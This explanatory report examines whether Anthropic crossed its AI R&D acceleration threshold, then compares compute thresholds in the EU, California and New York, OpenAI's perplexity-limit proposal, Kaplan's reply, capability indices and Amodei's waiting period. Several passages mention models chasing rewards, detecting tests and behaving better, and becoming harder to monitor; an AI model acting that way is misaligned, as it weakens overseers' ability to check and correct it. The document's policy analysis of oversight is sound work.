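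The threshold is even harder to meet when the present pace is compared with what it would be without AI. If the earlier average pace was 1, METR estimates that the present pace is 2. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would now be 1.2, and Anthropic would need to reach 2.4 to double it. On METR's central figures, then, Anthropic had not observed the required doubling by October. A pace of 2 would be enough only if AI accounted for the entire increase.

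This makes the policy's condition about causes less important than it looks. If progress is twice what it would be without AI, AI must be responsible for the whole difference. The condition requires only that it is "plausible" that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and METR's guess of 80% easily satisfies it. This lenient wording matters only to someone who uses a historical baseline, as Cotra does.

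Estimates of the pace without AI also depend on how they account for computing power. Tadepalli's *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026) attributes less than 50% of the acceleration to AI after accounting for the extra chips that Anthropic probably gave its researchers for experiments. If half of the increase came from those chips, the pace without AI would be 1.5, and doubling it would require a pace of 3.

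Anthropic could reply that it bought those chips only because AI had made its researchers more productive. On that view, it wouldn't have bought them in a world without AI, so they shouldn't raise the baseline. But the policy lists increased computing power among the alternative explanations for faster progress, which suggests that they should. Counting the chips in the baseline raises the required pace from 2 to 3, which is more than the difference between Anthropic's August estimate and its November decision.

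### From faster researchers to faster progress

The threshold is about how fast models improve, but much of the evidence is about how much faster researchers work. The policy's example, described earlier, gives part of the conversion between the two. If training compute grows as usual, algorithms have to improve at three times the normal rate (27-fold a year instead of 3-fold) to double the overall rate of progress.

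The remaining step is to work out how much research labour this takes. Researchers also need chips to test their ideas, so Cotra uses a simple model in which labour and experiment compute matter equally:

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute stays on its usual path, tripling the rate requires 3² = 9 times the labour. In this example, half of normal progress comes from training compute, which doesn't change, so multiplying labour by L makes overall progress (1 + √L) / 2 times the normal pace.

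| Researchers' speed-up | Algorithmic progress | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1.4x | 1.2x |
| 4x | 2x | 1.5x |
| 9x | 3x | 2x |
| 12x | 3.5x | 2.2x |

The speed-ups here mean that a researcher gets through several days of work in one day, including the reading, thinking and meetings. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that with a 4x speed-up, a company would be indifferent between keeping its present AI and having no AI but staff who do four hours of work in every hour without tiring. Cotra warns against picturing a larger team instead, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one.

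Cotra starts from slightly different numbers and thinks doubling overall progress would need algorithms to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. The 2.5 figure would be right if algorithms normally provided two-thirds of progress rather than half. Cotra widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size and cause of the acceleration are uncertain, then squares it to get a labour speed-up of 4x to 9x.

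Cotra then raises the estimate to about 10x, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. Suppose that research labour normally has to double every year to keep algorithms improving at a steady rate. At triple that rate, researchers use up three years' worth of easy ideas in one, so labour has to grow eightfold each year. If hiring still only doubles it, the speed-up from AI has to quadruple each year. A 5x speed-up that doubled progress at the start would have to reach 10x six months later to maintain that pace.

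This is close to the 12x that Anthropic's staff reported in the polls mentioned earlier, and Cotra finds the match surprisingly good. But the match is weak support, because staff voted with emoji on Slack, METR treated the results as very loose evidence, and Cotra's range is wide.

Other evidence suggests a smaller effect. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in spring 2026 as in 2021–2024. If each line was as useful and as concise as before, every model that Kwa tried gave a researcher speed-up above 2x from coding agents alone. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions. Even if Kwa is right, 2x corresponds to overall progress only 1.2 times as fast, so a company could write eight times as much code and still be a long way from the threshold. (Kwa's figure is a minimum, so it doesn't rule out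 9x.)

The conversion depends heavily on how much labour matters compared with chips. Ryan Greenblatt's model, which Tadepalli uses, gives labour an exponent of 0.55 instead of 0.5, so the labour needed for a threefold rate falls from 9x to 7.4x. If the company also doubles its experiment compute relative to the usual path, the labour needed falls to 4.2x. If chips are a much tighter constraint and labour's exponent is 0.3, the labour needed rises to 39x, and staff who really did work 12 times as fast would not be enough to double progress.

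People can therefore draw opposite conclusions from METR's finding. If they trust the estimate of doubled progress, they can infer, as Cotra does, that AI has sped up researchers enormously. Those who doubt a 10x speed-up can instead infer that AI caused less of the acceleration than METR thinks, or that the benchmarks exaggerate it. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to make progress only 1.15x to 1.3x as fast in 2026. Even 1.3x implies a labour speed-up of about 2.6x on Cotra's simple model.

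### What the decision required of Anthropic

The decision called only for Anthropic's own plans, such as logging all critical development work. Anthropic also wants its staff to become better at finding ways around its safeguards than all the participants in its established bug-bounty programmes combined. The decision didn't require the company to pause training, withdraw Mythos 5.2 or meet the standards it recommends for the whole industry.

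The logging plan responds to a risk Anthropic described to investors, that the company may lose sight of processes that then become hard for anyone to understand or control. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, and staff review about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. Complete logs would make later investigations easier, but AI would still do nearly all the reading.

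The strictest consequence of crossing the threshold is that heavily redacted Risk Reports need outside review. This rule covers reports on models that Anthropic concludes have crossed the threshold, but in November Anthropic concluded that the company had met it and that Mythos 5.2 had not. Taken literally, the rule wouldn't require a review of a report on Mythos 5.2 alone.

Elsewhere in the policy, Anthropic lists externally reviewed Risk Reports among its own plans for this situation, but a footnote says the list only summarises commitments made in other sections. Anthropic let METR review the August report before declaring that it had crossed any threshold, so it may well arrange another review whether or not the rule applies. A reviewer chosen under the rule must have no financial interest in Anthropic and gets 30 days to comment on a version with only legally necessary redactions. But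 the reviewer can't publish confidential information, so the public could again get a conclusion without the evidence for it.

Anthropic's promise to delay development when it has a clear lead probably doesn't apply either. A week after the decision, OpenAI released its first model rated High for self-improvement. That rating is easier to reach than Anthropic's threshold, but the release would make it hard to establish that Anthropic has a clear lead.

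The policy requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, so a fuller explanation is due by mid-February 2027. In that report, the company must discuss whether it has crossed the threshold and whether it meets the standards it recommends for the industry. If Anthropic determines before then that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from automated research than any it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis of that model within 30 days.

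## Training compute and text prediction as stand-ins for capability

METR needed 11 weeks at Anthropic to estimate how much AI progress had accelerated there, and the estimate still had a wide margin of error. No regulator could do that for every new model. Lawmakers have mostly avoided defining intelligence and have set thresholds on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which is easier to measure. In November 2026, OpenAI suggested a different measure, based on how well a model predicts text.

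### Compute thresholds in law

A company can estimate its training compute in advance by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time. Suppose it plans to run 20,000 chips for 100 days at 40% of their top speed, which is 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip. The total is about 7 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European Union's threshold but below those of California and New York.

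| Law | Threshold | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (these duties began in August 2025) | More than 10²⁵ operations | The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure |
| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | More than 10²⁶ operations | The developer must publish a report when it releases the model and tell the state about critical safety incidents; if its revenue exceeds $500 million a year, it must also publish a safety framework and assess catastrophic risks |
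| New York's RAISE Act (due to take effect in January 2027) | More than 10²⁶ operations | Large developers must publish a safety framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours |

In the EU, exceeding the compute threshold creates only a presumption of systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk from the most capable general models. A company can try to rebut it by showing that its model is less dangerous than expected from its training compute, and the Commission can impose the same duties on a model below the threshold. California's threshold is more rigid. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations falls below it and so isn't a "frontier model" under SB 53, however capable it is.

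A fixed number also covers less and less over time, because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* finds that the compute needed for a given capability falls several-fold a year, perhaps tenfold or more, though the estimates are very uncertain. Suppose it falls threefold a year. After t years, a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take

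10²⁶ / 3ᵗ

This drops below 10²⁵ when 3ᵗ exceeds 10, after log(10)/log(3), or about 2.1 years. A model trained then with the same ability as one covered by all three laws today would fall under none of them. The drop would take one year with a tenfold yearly gain and 3.3 years with a twofold gain. To keep covering models of the same ability in the threefold case, lawmakers would have to cut the threshold by two-thirds every year.

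*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) reports a disclosure by Sam McCandlish that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and often far fewer. California doesn't require a release report for a model below that threshold. If a company has trained even one model above it, company-wide duties still apply, such as publishing a safety framework.

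Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a company could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single training run. According to 机器之心, Anthropic has asked lawmakers since June to lower the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵. In the threefold example, the lower threshold would offset about two years of efficiency gains, after which the same problem would return.

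### Computing after pre-training and during use

Developers first pre-train a language model to predict a vast amount of text, then use reinforcement learning to make it better at solving problems and following instructions. The EU and California count the operations in both stages toward a model's total training compute. But this total counts every operation equally, even though an operation used for reinforcement learning may add much more or much less ability than one used for pre-training.

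Neither law counts the computing used to run a finished model. A model can solve harder problems if it reasons at length before answering, and its owner can run one copy for a minute or thousands of copies for a month. None of this changes the training total. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in its index of capabilities to April 2024, around when reasoning models appeared and the leading companies began to use more reinforcement learning. So training compute became a worse measure of ability at about the time states were writing it into law.

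Compute is still useful for deciding which companies to look at first. Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource in AI research, since companies also need it for experiments and for generating training data. A threshold on a company's total compute would be harder to avoid than one on a single training run, but it would also cover companies that use their chips only to serve customers.

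### How perplexity works

A language model divides text into tokens and gives each possible next token a probability. To test its predictions, researchers take text that it hasn't seen and look up the probability p it gave to each token that actually came next. For N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p)

Suppose a model gave the three tokens of a phrase probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. These multiply to 1/64, so the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. This is the same average uncertainty as choosing among four equally likely tokens. Perplexity would be 2 if the model gave each token a probability of 1/2, and 1 if it gave each a probability of 1.

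Better prediction also means better compression. With an efficient code, a token with probability 1/8 takes three bits to store and one with probability 1/2 takes one bit, so the phrase takes six bits with the first model and three with the second. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes modern AI in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) as mostly a set of methods for harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a very good compressor.

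Companies usually report the logarithm of perplexity, known as log-perplexity or pre-training loss. OpenAI measures it on text held back from its own codebase. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms per token, the typical probability assigned to the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. Because the difference between GPT-4 and the model that does original mathematics is only seven percentage points, a limit based on this measure would have to be precise to the second or third decimal place.

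### OpenAI's proposal

Pachocki published these figures on 22 November and suggested that companies adopt common limits, which each company would commit not to cross until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. On 30 November OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, made a broader proposal in *People must remain in control of the future* to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that these limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's abilities grew. Altman and Brockman back perplexity as the shared measure and call it OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ". They don't say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

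As a stand-in for capability, perplexity has the advantage of summing up a broad range of abilities in one number, and it reaches a ceiling later than most benchmarks. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning, when they might still stop training. It may give warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test.

But a perplexity score of 0.70 doesn't show whether a model is better than a typical adult, a professor or a whole company, so it can't by itself limit how far AI exceeds people. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay from September, had argued that machine intelligence isn't directly comparable to human intelligence and can become very dangerous without matching every human ability. Altman and Brockman avoid this problem by tying the first limit to whether people can still monitor what models do. That is a better test of human control than any comparison of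 intelligence, but someone has to measure how well monitoring works and then find the perplexity at which it fails.

Nobody knows in advance which abilities will appear at which log-perplexity score. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70, and OpenAI's best internal model was at 0.732 in November. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. At the newer pace, OpenAI would go from 0.732 to a limit of 0.70 in about two and a half months, compared with about 17 months at the older pace.

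Part of the recent fall could be an artefact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions that the philosopher Toby Ord raised this possibility and that OpenAI admits to having little held-out text. Mowshowitz doubts that an artefact explains the curve, but notes that scores also depend on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. If a tokenizer split the three-token phrase above into six tokens and the model still needed six bits for the whole phrase, perplexity would fall from 4 to 2 even though the model's predictions had not improved.

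Applying the same limit to every company would therefore require a common test. Anthropic uses different text and different units, and on its scale even the first Claude, from March 2023, had a loss of 0.313, so a limit of 0.70 would be meaningless there. Companies could remove the tokenizer problem by measuring loss per character on the same secret text, but they would need an outsider to keep that text out of everyone's training data.

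### Anthropic's reply

Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

The first is that it leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

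| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the same pattern at Anthropic, where three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss indicates a model's likely minimum capability but not its maximum. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also singles out the comparison of GPT-4o with o3.

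This is a strong argument against relying on loss alone, but Pachocki didn't quite propose that. Kaplan's summary says the common limits would use loss "and other measurements". A loss limit's effect also depends on how fast models improve without better pre-training. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates this from 19 reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on the Epoch index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. At those rates, reaching a level 20 points above today's would take about 18 months without a limit and 35 months with one. The real delay might be shorter, because companies under a limit would put much more effort into methods it didn't restrict.

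Kaplan's second objection is that a company could easily make its model's loss look worse without weakening the product customers pay for. It could change how training winds down, or give the model an extra objective besides predicting text. Ivanov's extreme example is a model that can never output the letter Z. It gives the first Z in the test text a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite even if it does everything else very well. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might miss a slightly unusual training schedule, which a company could also adopt for honest reasons.

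The third objection is about safety. If companies can't improve pre-training, Kaplan expects them to apply heavier reinforcement learning to smaller models. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments, and a mistake in how one assigns rewards can teach a model to chase scores or misbehave. As evidence that better pre-training helps, Kaplan compared four models with the same later training. In automated audits, the misbehaviour score fell from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

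Kaplan calls this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to detect that it was being tested, and may have behaved better as a result. Better pre-training could also make models harder to monitor. Companies monitor models partly by reading their written reasoning, and Pachocki warned in September that better pre-training makes models much smarter without any. Kaplan accepts this but expects the AI systems that do the monitoring to improve as well. Four audit scores are too little evidence to show which kind of progress is harder to supervise, but they are a reason not to assume that a limit on pre-training would be safer than no limit.

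### What a composite index measures

A composite index measures the finished model, after reinforcement learning. The notes in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explain that it uses item response theory, a method that makers of school exams use to compare pupils who sat different papers. In its basic form, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores rise with capability. The analysts choose the values that best fit all the published results together.

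Suppose a = 1 on every test. Model A scores 50% on a medium test, so its capability equals that test's difficulty. Model B scores 73% on the same test, which puts it one unit above A. B also scores 27% on a hard test, so that test must be one unit above B and two above A. The formula predicts that A would score about 12% on the hard test, although A never took it. The index can therefore cover several years of models, even though the old models failed the new tests and no one gives the new models the old tests.

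A threshold of 180 on Anthropic's version would have covered two of Anthropic's internal models, which scored 181.8 in September and 186.3 in November. It would have covered none of the released models whose scores Kaplan gave, including Fable 5.2 at 179.4 and GPT-6.2 Astra at 176.4. But Anthropic tested Claude with its best internal settings and OpenAI's models with public ones. Fable 5.2 was only 0.6 points short, so the choice of settings could decide whether a model crossed the threshold.

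The index is harder to game than perplexity, because a company that wanted a low score would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results. Its main weakness is that it measures only what its benchmarks cover and averages the results. A model specialised in designing viruses could score poorly overall and still be very dangerous, so an index can't replace separate thresholds for biology and cybersecurity. The score also comes too late to prevent a training run, although it could still be used to prevent a release.

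Correcting compute for better algorithms doesn't avoid the need for such an index. Effective compute, the scale in some of Anthropic's policies, depends on how much computing it takes to reach "equal capability", which has to be defined. The AI Futures Project gives this as one reason its forecasting model now displays the Epoch index by default instead of effective compute. The project assumes a fixed number of index points for every tenfold increase in effective compute. The index doesn't seem to have such a fixed relationship with perplexity. According to 机器之心, METR found that OpenAI's loss had been falling four to ten times faster since early 2026 without a similar acceleration in the index.

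### Amodei's waiting period

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a different kind of limit in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). One of his five principles for legislation was to set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. After training a much stronger model, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Researchers could keep working with older models in the meantime, and evaluators would have time to test the new one.

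Such a rule needs a measure of how much stronger a model is, and different measures can give different results. Compute would miss improvements from better algorithms. Loss would have missed the step from GPT-4o to o1, which added 15.5 points on Anthropic's index with no change in loss. An index would catch that step, but the rule would also have to specify which earlier model to use for comparison. For example, Fable 5 scored 169.9, Fable 5.1 scored 174.6 and Fable 5.2 scored 179.4. If "much stronger" meant at least five points and the company compared each model with the one before, neither update would trigger a wait, even though together they add 9.5 points. Comparing each model with the last one that had gone through a wait would prevent this.

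The size of the gain that triggers a rule matters as much as the measure used. Anthropic's internal models gained 10.5 points between August and November. At that pace, a five-point rule would apply about every six weeks, so the next model would often be ready before the wait for the last one had ended. A ten-point rule would apply about every three months.

The most relevant measure would be how much a model speeds up AI research, since that is what the wait is meant to control. Kaplan wants companies to track it, along with an index and tests of whether models can evade monitoring. Lorica also thinks the share of development work done by AI deserves at least as much attention as model performance. But a company can't observe a new model's effect on its research until researchers use the model, which the rule would forbid. An index could therefore start the wait, and evaluators could use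 the time to try the model on past research problems with known answers. An imperfect measure is easier to accept here than in a limit on training, because a company whose model is overrated by the index loses the use of it for two or three months, whereas a badly placed limit on perplexity could stop a project indefinitely.
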